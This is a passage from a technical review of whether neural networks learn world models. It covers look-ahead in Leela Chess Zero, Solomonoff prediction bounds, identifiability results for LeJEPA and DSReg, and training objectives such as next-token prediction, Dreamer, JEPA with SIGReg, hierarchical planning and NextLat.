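Most of the evidence comes from networks that researchers trained for the experiment. An exception is Leela Chess Zero, one of the best chess programs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that in certain positions its network represents the best moves several turns ahead, and that its choice of move depends on these representations. This evidence of look-ahead doesn't show that Leela can reconstruct a hidden state, because Leela, unlike the Othello network, receives the board as input.

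The evidence for large language models is more piecemeal. Li and colleagues discuss a 2021 experiment in which a language model read descriptions of a series of actions, and researchers could partly recover the resulting situation from the model's activity. Li and colleagues call this a *local world model* because nothing suggested that the same representation helped with text on other subjects. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them when a task required it.

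Researchers can't simply repeat the taxi analysis on a leading language model. Beckmann and colleagues could compare the network with a complete list of intersections and streets, but nobody has such a list for the world that ordinary text describes. Calculating the correct belief after every sequence of letters, as Shai and colleagues did, becomes impractical for sources much simpler than language. Researchers can still test one part of a model at a time. For instance, they can change the model's representation of a city's location and check whether its answers about the city's travel times, climate and neighbouring countries all change to match.

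## Does good prediction pin down the true state of the world?

In principle, a learner can come to predict any computable stream of data almost perfectly without knowing anything about its source. Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in 1964. It considers every program $p$ that could run on some universal computer $U$, and gives a program of $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The programs whose output begins with the data so far, $x$, have a total weight of

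$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The predicted probability of a 1 is the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the stream. The program starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and is never wrong, so $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-1000}$. Each new bit multiplies $M(x)$ by the probability that the method gave to that bit, so $M(x)$ at least halves whenever that probability is 1/2 or less. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the stream. Across the whole stream, the amounts by which the probabilities given to the bits fall short of 1 add up to at most $1000 \ln 2 \approx 693$, by a bound in *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

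The guarantee extends to streams that involve chance. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a stream of 0s and 1s, if $M_t$ is the predicted probability that bit $t$ is 1 and $\mu_t$ is the true one, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

With $K = 1{,}000$, the total is at most 347, so the average squared error over the first million bits is below 0.0004. Solomonoff proved a result of this kind 14 years after proposing the method. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key justification for using the method on long streams of low complexity.

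Nobody can run this method exactly, because $M$ is incomputable (*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, 2020). Calculating $M(x)$ would require knowing which programs will ever output $x$, and no general procedure can identify the ones that run for ever without doing so. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is.

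Even unlimited computing power would not settle what the world is like. Suppose two programs predict the positions of a lone planet, one from a stored ellipse and the other from Newton's law of gravitation, and their outputs agree to the last digit. If each extra bit of length halves a program's weight and the first program is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight of the second, both before any data arrive and after any amount of data. The ratio could change only if the programs disagreed about an event, such as the passage of a star. In a different programming language, the second program might be shorter.

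### The same state in different coordinates

One response is to define the state by its observable consequences. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic state recovery through prediction*, treat a state as the complete list of answers to a fixed set of possible measurements. Two descriptions that give the same answers then count as the same state. Let $L$ be the smallest worst-case error with which anyone could predict some target measurements from a network's representation, and $R$ the smallest worst-case error in recovering the whole list. They prove that

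$$L\le R\le\omega(2L),$$

where $\omega(r)$ is the greatest difference between two states whose target measurements differ by at most $r$. If the only target in the corridor is the present sensor reading, a representation that merges cells 1 and 3 can predict it perfectly, so $L = 0$, but $R$ stays large. With the readings after a move left and after a move right as further targets, every cell has its own set of answers, and perfect prediction implies perfect recovery.

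"Recovery" here means only that the state can be calculated from the representation, though the calculation may be extremely complicated. *SplitJEPA* (2026) similarly points out that an encoder can keep all the information about the state while leaving its coordinates undetermined. The coordinates matter a great deal for linear probes and for people trying to read the model.

The classic results on this problem come from *independent component analysis* (ICA), a method for recovering independent latent variables from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. When each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, ICA works if at most one voice has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that it fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019 for *disentangled* representations,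 which have a separate number for each factor that varies in the data. They showed that unlabelled examples are not enough to identify such a representation without assumptions about the data or the model.

An example with two variables shows why. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are a toy car's coordinates on a floor, independent of each other and each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. We can define new coordinates by rotating every point about the origin by 180° times its distance from the origin. The points (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) go to (0, 0.5), (−1, 0) and (2, 0), so a straight line becomes a spiral. Each point stays at the same distance from the origin, and the probability density depends only on that distance, so the new coordinates are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with only unordered snapshots of the car, however many, could not tell which pair of coordinates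 was the original. For independent variables with other continuous distributions, one can transform each variable into a Gaussian, apply the same rotation and reverse the transformation.

Several kinds of extra information can break the tie:

- **Time.** When the car moves 0.1 from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), its twisted position moves by 0.34. A learner that sees successive moments can prefer the coordinates that change more smoothly.
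- **Auxiliary variables.** A recorded quantity, such as the time of day, may change the distribution of one latent variable and leave the others alone.
- **Sparse mechanisms.** If each latent variable affects only a few others, or only a few observations, a scrambled version usually has more dependencies than the original.
- **Interventions.** A push along one axis changes one true coordinate but usually both twisted ones. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses actions to identify individual variables, under assumptions that are hard to verify in real settings.

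### A guarantee for Gaussian worlds

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is a network that learns by predicting the representation of a missing or future input rather than the input itself. LeJEPA is a simple version. It is trained on pairs of related observations, such as nearby video frames, to give both members of a pair similar representations while keeping the overall distribution of representations Gaussian. The Gaussian requirement prevents the network from giving every input the same representation.

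In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, gave conditions under which this training recovers the world's latent variables. They consider $N$ latent variables $z$ that are independent and change independently. The distribution is the same at both moments, and each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise. The main theorem also requires the variables to be Gaussian and to change according to

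$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two moments. An unknown function $g$, which may be highly nonlinear, turns $z$ into the observation. The network $f$ turns the observation into a representation, and $h = f\circ g$ is the whole path from latent variables to representation. Training looks for

$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

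Each component of $h$ has variance 1, so bringing paired representations closer is the same as raising the correlation between them. The problem is then to find the function of the latent variables whose paired values are most correlated.

Any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance can be divided into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The right building blocks are the Hermite polynomials, which begin with $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$ and are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging the quadratic one over the noise gives

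$$\mathbb{E}[z'^2-1\mid z]=\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1),$$

so its correlation between the two moments is $\rho^2$. For degree $d$ the correlation is $\rho^d$, and parts of different degrees do not correlate across the pair. If a fraction $w_d$ of a feature's variance has degree $d$, the feature's total correlation is therefore

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\le\rho,$$

and it equals $\rho$ only when the feature is entirely linear.

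With $\rho = 0.9$, a feature whose variance is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.729=0.866$ between successive moments, compared with 0.9 for a linear feature. The toy car's twisted coordinates have a correlation of at most about 0.73, because about 99% of their variance is of degree 3 or higher. Pairs of successive moments therefore rule out these coordinates, which snapshots could not do.

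At the optimum, every component of $h$ is linear, and the Gaussian condition restricts $h$ to the form $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The representation then follows the same transition rule as the latent variables. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, taking standard background results as axioms.

### Other distributions, imperfect training and planning

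A converse theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Training favours the features that change most slowly. For the slowest feature to be a linear function of a latent variable, the slope of that variable's log density must also be linear. The log density is then a downward parabola, which makes the variable Gaussian.

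For other distributions, the slowest feature still keeps the values in order but distorts the distances between them. For example, if an agent wanders at random between two walls, the slowest function of its position is half a cosine wave, which squeezes together positions near either wall. Ordinary linear ICA has the opposite weakness, in that it cannot separate Gaussian variables.

The converse applies to variables that lie on straight lines. Directions and joint angles lie on curved spaces, and *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these. It proves that a state distributed uniformly over a sphere can also be recovered, up to a rotation or reflection, if the designer makes the representation match that distribution. So the Gaussian is not the only distribution that allows recovery, but the designer has to know the shape of the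 state space beforehand.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum. Suppose the distance between paired representations exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the covariance of the representation is from the identity matrix. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

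For the feature that is 20% cubic, $\delta$ is 0.068 and the bound is 0.52, while the true error is 0.21. The bound becomes useless as $\rho$ approaches 1. When the two observations are almost identical, even a badly distorted feature barely changes between them, so training penalises distortion very little.

Recovering the state up to a rotation is enough for some kinds of planning. Rotations preserve distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal will choose the same actions in the learned coordinates as in the true ones. The planner still has to learn what each action does, which this theorem assumes is known. The result does not extend to a cost on one latent variable, such as a penalty for raising the arm, unless the designer can express that cost in the rotated coordinates. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, write that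 distances in the representation have a physical meaning only given the recovery that Klindt and colleagues proved.

### Tests on simulated worlds and a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues first trained networks on artificial worlds with between 2 and 4,096 latent variables. They measured success with $R^2$, the share of the latent variables' variation that a linear formula could recover from the representation. $R^2$ stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables, whereas a linear formula applied directly to the observations reached only 0.73 to 0.78. At 4,096 variables, $R^2$ fell to 0.66 because the batches of 256 examples were too small to estimate the covariance. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. Conditions were ideal, since the data never ran out and the encoder's design mirrored that of the function that had scrambled the variables, which guaranteed that the network could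 undo the scrambling.

Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on a simulated robot arm. The latent variables were the angles of its two joints, and the networks received only 64 × 64 pixel images. They trained some networks on random poses that followed the theory's Gaussian rule, and others on pairs of frames showing an arm that a trained policy was moving towards targets.

| Training pairs | Correlation: shoulder / wrist | $R^2$, representation from angles | $R^2$, shoulder / wrist from representation |
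|---|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 overall |
| Policy, 2 frames apart | 0.999 / 0.996 | −0.47 | 0.73 / 0.01 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.992 / 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.915 / 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.77 |

On the policy's data, a linear formula predicting the representation from the joint angles never explained more than half of the variation. Predicting the angles from the representation looks better, with about 80% of the variation explained for both joints at the best spacing. A negative value for variation explained means the formula did worse than always guessing the average.

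One cause is that the joints moved at different speeds. The theorem requires all latent variables to have the same $\rho$. If they don't, a nonlinear function of a slow variable can be more predictable than a faster variable. With frames two apart, the shoulder's correlation was 0.999. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic function of the shoulder angle would have a correlation of $0.999^2 \approx 0.998$, compared with 0.996 for the wrist. A network with only two outputs would then do better to use both for the shoulder, which fits the wrist's score of 0.01. In a separate test with Gaussian variables of different speeds, Klindt and colleagues saw nonlinear functions of slower variables replace faster variables in this way.

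The policy's angles were not Gaussian either. It kept the wrist mostly near two positions, close to the joint's limits. The shoulder could turn all the way round, so angles a full turn apart produced the same image, and 13.6% of the recorded shoulder angles were more than half a turn from zero. Nicollier and colleagues argue that the natural state space of a two-joint arm is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which a Gaussian target has to distort.

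The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from these violations, because Klindt and colleagues tested every network on random Gaussian poses. Those poses were unlike the training data of the networks trained on the policy's movements. The experiment also can't show how much each violation mattered, since several occurred at once. It does show that the same arm and camera can produce an excellent or a poor state representation depending on how the arm moved during data collection.

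Nobody has a list of the true latent variables for photographs, so Klindt and colleagues trained linear probes to detect features that people had annotated, such as unusual pose or lighting. LeJEPA did better than four other self-supervised encoders on eight of the nine features that had enough examples. Its average accuracy was 67.7%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a good result for the method but weak evidence that it had recovered the latent variables of natural images.

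### From a rotation to single variables

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. Let $z_1$ be the cup's position and $z_2$ the knife's. A network that recovers the state up to a rotation might represent it as

$$a=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The representation loses no information, but raising $a$ by 1 moves both objects by 0.71. To move only the cup, the robot has to change $a$ and $b$ together, in a proportion that training does not determine. No test of the representation's distribution can identify this proportion, because $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussians just like $z_1$ and $z_2$, with the same correlation over time.

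DSReg, which Zheng and colleagues released in October 2026, instead uses information about which observations depend on each variable. Suppose the cup's position affects three pixels and the knife's affects two others, which makes five dependencies. The rotated variables $a$ and $b$ each affect all five pixels, which makes ten. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every latent variable, up to sign and order, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observations. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, so DSReg could still distinguish the cup from a lamp that affects all five pixels.

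The proof assumes that the representation is already correct up to a rotation or reflection, and that no fixed combination of the variables' effects on a pixel cancels out. In practice, the method samples states and uses regression to estimate how the observations near each one vary with the representation. It then picks the rotation that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of these dependencies. The original network needs no retraining, and rotating its output loses no information.

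With encoders trained on pixels from rendered scenes, DSReg matched the true variables as closely as a rotation fitted with the correct labels did. Standard methods that use only the distribution of the representation left the variables mixed. When Zheng and colleagues gave two variables identical sets of dependencies, DSReg found the plane that contained both but could not separate them, as the theory predicts.

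Taken literally, the condition on dependencies is harder for camera images to meet than the cup and knife example suggests. If either object can appear anywhere in the picture, then across all possible scenes both positions affect every pixel, so the sets of pixels they affect are identical. The practical method may still separate them, because it measures dependencies near particular states, where the cup and knife occupy different pixels, but the theorem does not cover that case. A single cup's horizontal and vertical positions are harder to separate, because both affect much the same pixels even in one scene. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

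### How realistic are the assumptions?

Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption partly by noting that task-relevant quantities are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. This is plausible for the temperature of a room, but much less so for whether a door is locked or which cell of a corridor an agent occupies. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables are Gaussian.

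Independence is an equally strong requirement. When a robot picks up a cup, the positions of its hand and the cup stop being independent. Most scenes also contain variables that change at very different speeds, such as the positions of a fly and the furniture in a room. A network with enough outputs might represent both the fast and slow variables, but the theorem requires exactly as many outputs as latent variables. In tests on the spiral twist, the network filled its spare outputs with nonlinear functions of the variables it had already found.

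The theorem's guarantee can also fail to carry over to training software. LeJEPA's training penalizes departures from a Gaussian representation but does not force the representation to be exactly Gaussian. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs small worlds in which this changes which encoders are best. One world has two scenes, each with two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as lighting. An encoder that ignores the detail has only two possible outputs, so its output distribution is far from Gaussian. A different encoder, which distinguishes the two versions, matches paired observations less well, but its outputs are closer to Gaussian. Its total loss is below 0.37, while every encoder that ignores the detail has a loss above 0.41. The best encoders therefore all keep the irrelevant detail, and some differ from each other by more than a change of sign. Xu's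 worlds are finite, so they do not contradict the theorem, but the penalty may have similar effects wherever the true state comes in a few distinct kinds.

Details that are irrelevant to the scene can still matter for prediction. In another of Xu's experiments, the next symbol depended on both the scene and a detail of its presentation. Predictions from a representation that closely matched the scene had a log loss 0.29 nats higher than predictions from one trained to predict the symbol. The representation trained for prediction kept the detail, which the other had mostly discarded.

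There may also be no single set of true variables to find. A robot needs two coordinates to locate a cup on a table, but these could be distances along the table's edges or a distance and a direction from the robot's base. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) discusses a similar doubt about whether data have a true sparse generating process, and says this may be a philosophical question that no data will settle. The theorems avoid the question by assuming that one set of coordinates is independent and Gaussian.

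The most limiting assumption behind these results is that each observation determines the state. This fails even in the corridor. Until the agent has located itself, any network can recover at most a belief state, even from a history of moves and readings. These belief states lie in a triangle, which neither the Gaussian theorem nor its extension to spheres covers.

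## Which training objectives turn a raw stream into a world model?

A single observation seldom reveals the whole state, so a practical training method must also get the network to carry information forward from earlier observations. Researchers use four main kinds of objective. A network can learn to predict the next token or frame, reconstruct each observation from a compact state, predict the representation of an observation, or predict its own next internal state.

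### Predicting the next token or frame

Language models have the simplest objective, as do the networks that learned Othello and taxi routes. For a sequence of tokens $x_1,x_2,\dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t \ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

which is small when the network gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. In the corridor, after a first reading of "wall" and a move right, the best prediction gives "wall" and "open" 1/2 each and costs 0.69. From then on the history determines the agent's cell, so a network that keeps track of it can predict every further reading at no cost.

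In principle, this loss rewards completeness, because a network that gives the right probabilities for the next token after every history also gives the right probabilities for all longer continuations. What the network learns depends on what the tokens stand for. Zhu points out that the same objective can teach dynamics if the next token is an observation, or a policy if it is an action.

A prediction loss rewards consistency only indirectly. Two histories that end in the same state have the same correct predictions, but the loss is averaged over the data, so it barely changes if the model's predictions for the two differ slightly or if the model makes large errors after rare histories. The loss also does not favour an interpretable representation of the state.

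A network can also learn most of a task without learning the hard part. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) discusses a puzzle in which several chains of numbered nodes start from one centre. The network reads a list of all the connections and has to write out the path from the centre to a given end node. During training, its input includes the correct path so far, so after the first step it can find each node by looking up the previous one in the list. Only the first step, choosing the chain, requires looking ahead, and networks trained to predict the next token struggle with it.

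Predicting several tokens at once rewards a network for looking ahead, but it can also teach false rules. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Training the model to also predict two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D, which appears in neither route. C and D both lead to E, so learning to predict E from A strengthened A's connections to both.

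Nobody can list all possible next frames of a video, and a network that minimises squared pixel error will output their average. If the next frame is equally likely to show a wall or open space, that average is a half-transparent wall that no camera would record. Many video generators therefore learn to turn random noise into one possible frame.

### Reconstructing observations from a compact state

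Designers can force a network to summarise the past. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, whose third version, DreamerV3, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its world model has a recurrent memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the newest frame $x_t$, and each step has four parts:

1. The model updates its memory from the previous memory, code and action.
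2. A predictor uses the memory alone to guess the code, before the frame arrives.
3. An encoder computes the code from the memory and the frame.
4. A decoder reconstructs the frame from the memory and the code. Other small networks predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$.

Guessing the code and then correcting it mirrors the two steps of a belief update. If $p_t$ is the predictor's distribution over codes and $q_t$ the encoder's, the loss at each step is

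$$-\ln p(x_t,r_t,c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\big)+0.1\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)]\big).$$

KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and sg ("stop-gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first KL term trains the predictor to match the encoder. The second, with a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to produce predictable codes. By themselves, these terms would favour a code that never changes, but that would make reconstruction worse.

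Hafner and colleagues also switch off each KL term when it falls below 1 nat (a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats). This leaves more room for informative codes but makes the loss insensitive to small uncertainties. Suppose the code in the corridor contained only the sensor reading. A predictor that always gave "wall" and "open" a probability of 1/2 each would have a KL of 0.69, so its loss would be no higher than a perfect predictor's, even after the agent had located itself.

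DreamerV3's policy learns from imagined sequences 16 steps long. With one set of training settings, the agent outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

Dreamer 4 learns from recordings instead of playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a network of 400 million parameters to compress video frames and reconstruct them, often with much of the picture hidden. They then froze it and trained a dynamics model of 1.6 billion parameters on the compressed frames. The dynamics model receives a mixture of the true next frame's representation $z$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

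$$\tilde z=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau z,$$

and learns to recover $z$, given the earlier frames and the actions. To imagine a frame, it starts from pure noise ($\tau=0$) and removes the noise in four steps. Different noise can lead to different futures, so the model does not have to predict their average.

The data were 2,541 hours of human play. In 1,000 one-hour test games, the agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. A person also tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside the world model. Fourteen were possible in Dreamer 4, compared with five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model that added structures the player had not built.

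Dreamer 4 still has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Reconstruction rewards completeness about what the camera currently shows, not about what was there ten seconds ago. DreamerV3's KL terms reward agreement between what the model predicts and what it observes, but only one step at a time. The decoder helps with interpretability by turning imagined states into pictures, but the rules that produced those states remain hidden in the network's weights.

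### Predicting representations

Training a compact state to reconstruct its input can waste the state's limited room on useless detail. Suppose each image from the corridor contains 10,000 dots of random static and one dot that shows whether the agent is at a wall. If the state has room for 100 dots, storing any 100 of them reduces the reconstruction error equally, so the one useful dot gets no priority. A similar example in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the precise location of each blade of grass in a field.

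A JEPA has no decoder. Its loss is the distance between the representation its predictor outputs and the one its encoder computes from the actual observation. Including static would make the representation harder to predict, so the loss is lower when the encoder leaves it out.

But unpredictable details can matter, like the reading that reveals the agent's cell after its first move in the corridor. A JEPA could lower its prediction loss by ignoring that reading. The usual predictor also outputs a single representation instead of a distribution, so a squared-error loss would push it towards a point midway between "wall" and "open". *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as trading some ability to represent chance for efficiency and abstraction. Other researchers have built a JEPA that predicts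 distributions, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports only theory and toy experiments for it so far.

### Collapse and its remedies

The JEPA loss has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every observation the same representation and the predictor is never wrong. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this "complete collapse" and uses "dimensional collapse" for representations that vary in only a few dimensions.

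Some earlier methods train the encoder to give unrelated observations different representations, or force the components of the representation to vary independently. Others produce the targets with a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the encoder's. Balestriero and LeCun argue that each of these remedies has at least two of four faults: it can permit collapse, require a lot of computation for large batches or representations, depend on carefully tuned settings, or lack a theoretical justification. For instance, collapse is still possible with a teacher because a constant encoder would match a constant teacher perfectly.

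Teachers can still work well in practice. V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, learned to predict a teacher's representations of hidden parts of videos. The training data included over a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video with recorded actions. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It could pick up and place objects without task-specific training or rewards, but people had to supply images of the intermediate goals.

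LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty, called SIGReg, makes a teacher unnecessary. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for broad families of later tasks, simple predictors trained on the representations have the lowest expected error when the representations follow a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. It is hard to test directly whether points in hundreds of dimensions are Gaussian, so SIGReg projects them onto many random lines and tests the distribution along each one. A collapsed encoder fails these tests because it maps every input to the same point.

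Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used the penalty to train an encoder and a predictor together from pixels and actions. Their loss is

$$\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted representation, $Z$ is a batch of representations and $\lambda$ is the only setting that needs tuning. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large frozen encoder, and did better at Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Linear probes could read off the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with a correlation of 0.90.

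LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals in the simplest environment, which has two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a world with so few dimensions cannot easily fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows more generally that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice and that the target conflicts with the prediction loss. The prediction loss ties a representation's length to its direction, while the two are independent in the target Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari's own penalty constrains lengths and directions separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA's good results are therefore not evidence that real networks meet the conditions of the identifiability theorem.

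Even a perfectly Gaussian distribution of representations would not rule out every kind of collapse. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on DROID, a collection of robot videos from many different scenes. The encoder represented the scene and ignored the robot, and the model was useless for planning. This happened because the scene is easy to predict within a clip but varies enough across clips to fill a Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by adding a loss term that trains a small network to infer the robot's action from two successive representations, which is possible only if the representations contain information about the robot.

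A JEPA's loss thus rewards completeness only for what is predictable, and with a penalty such as SIGReg it favours features that change slowly. Like Dreamer's loss, it rewards agreement between predicted and observed states one step ahead, but a JEPA produces no images for people to check.

### Planning on several time scales

To plan with such a model, a program searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to that of a goal image. This can fail when the agent first has to move away from the goal, as a robot arm must when it fetches a cup from elsewhere on the table. As plans get longer, prediction errors also accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

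*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second predictor that takes longer steps. A planner uses this predictor to find a rough route to the goal, and the first state on the route becomes a subgoal for the ordinary short-step planner. On a real robot arm given only one image of the final goal, this raised the success rate for picking and placing from 0% to 70% with a cup and from 0% to 60% with a box. The tests with and without the hierarchy used the same low-level model and data, about 130 hours of robot recordings, so the hierarchy explains the improvement. The exact percentages are less certain, because the 50 trials behind each one covered only ten arrangements, and the five trials of each arrangement usually had the same result.

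Adding a hierarchy does not always help. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) kept a trained LeWorldModel fixed and added a high-level planner. With Push-T goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. Replacing the planner's subgoals with real future states from the recordings raised it to 73.3%, so most of the problem lay in the subgoals. The high-level planner had chosen combinations of actions unlike any in the training data, and the model wrongly predicted good results for them. Keeping the search close to combinations from the data, and following the planned subgoals in order, raised success to 64.0%.

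Both methods use one representation for all time scales. H-JEPA, from the company Advanced Machine Intelligence and several research institutes, trains a separate representation for each level. Each higher level encodes the states of the level below, takes steps twice as long, and has its own prediction loss and SIGReg penalty. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the higher levels kept the robot's position and lost most detail about its legs, whose movements are hard to predict far ahead.

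With three levels, H-JEPA raised success in the maze from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. A fourth level reduced success to 63%. A hierarchy with a single shared representation did only about half as well as the three-level H-JEPA. Better representations alone were not enough. A single-level planner that measured its distance to the goal in the three-level model's higher-level representations succeeded at most 22% of the time. On Push-T, a third level made results worse, probably because the short recordings left less usable training data. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot.

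On some tasks, changing how a model measures progress towards a goal may help as much as adding a hierarchy. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) keeps a single-level LeWorldModel but trains it to estimate the time needed to reach the goal. This beat the best H-JEPA results by 3.3% on a cube task and 6.0% on Push-T, but H-JEPA remained ahead on navigation.

### Predicting the network's own next state

Next-token training does not force a transformer to keep a summary of the past. NextLat adds such pressure. While the transformer learns to predict tokens, a small extra network has to predict the transformer's next internal state from its present state $h_t$ and the next token alone:

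$$\hat h_{t+1}=f(h_t,x_{t+1}).$$

The loss includes the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the true $h_{t+1}$, and the difference between the token predictions made from each. The extra network is not needed after training.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if the next-token and state predictions are exactly right, $h_t$ must be a belief state. This is because $h_t$ can be used to predict a token, $h_t$ and that token can be used to compute the next state, and these steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. So $h_t$ must contain all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future ones. For example, with the source that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the place in the cycle may not affect the next prediction, but it does affect later ones. If the transformer's present state omits that place, the extra network will fail to predict the next state.

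The test used Vafa and colleagues' random taxi routes, with six passes through the data. The last column gives an estimate of how many dimensions the internal states effectively use.

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression score | Valid with 75% detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
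| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

NextLat did best overall, but its advantage in compression is small. Vafa and colleagues' network scored 0.50 after one pass through the same data, so longer training may have helped more than the new objective. It is also unclear whether using fewer dimensions helps, because Beckmann and colleagues traced similar errors to overlapping directions for different intersections, and squeezing the map into fewer dimensions could increase the overlap. NextLat directly rewards completeness and a consistent rule for updating the state, but it does nothing to make the state or the rule readable.

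NextLat solved close to 100% of cases of the puzzle with chains of nodes. The benefits for ordinary language were much smaller. In 1.3-billion-parameter models, NextLat raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2% but made next-token predictions slightly worse.

### Pixels or representations?

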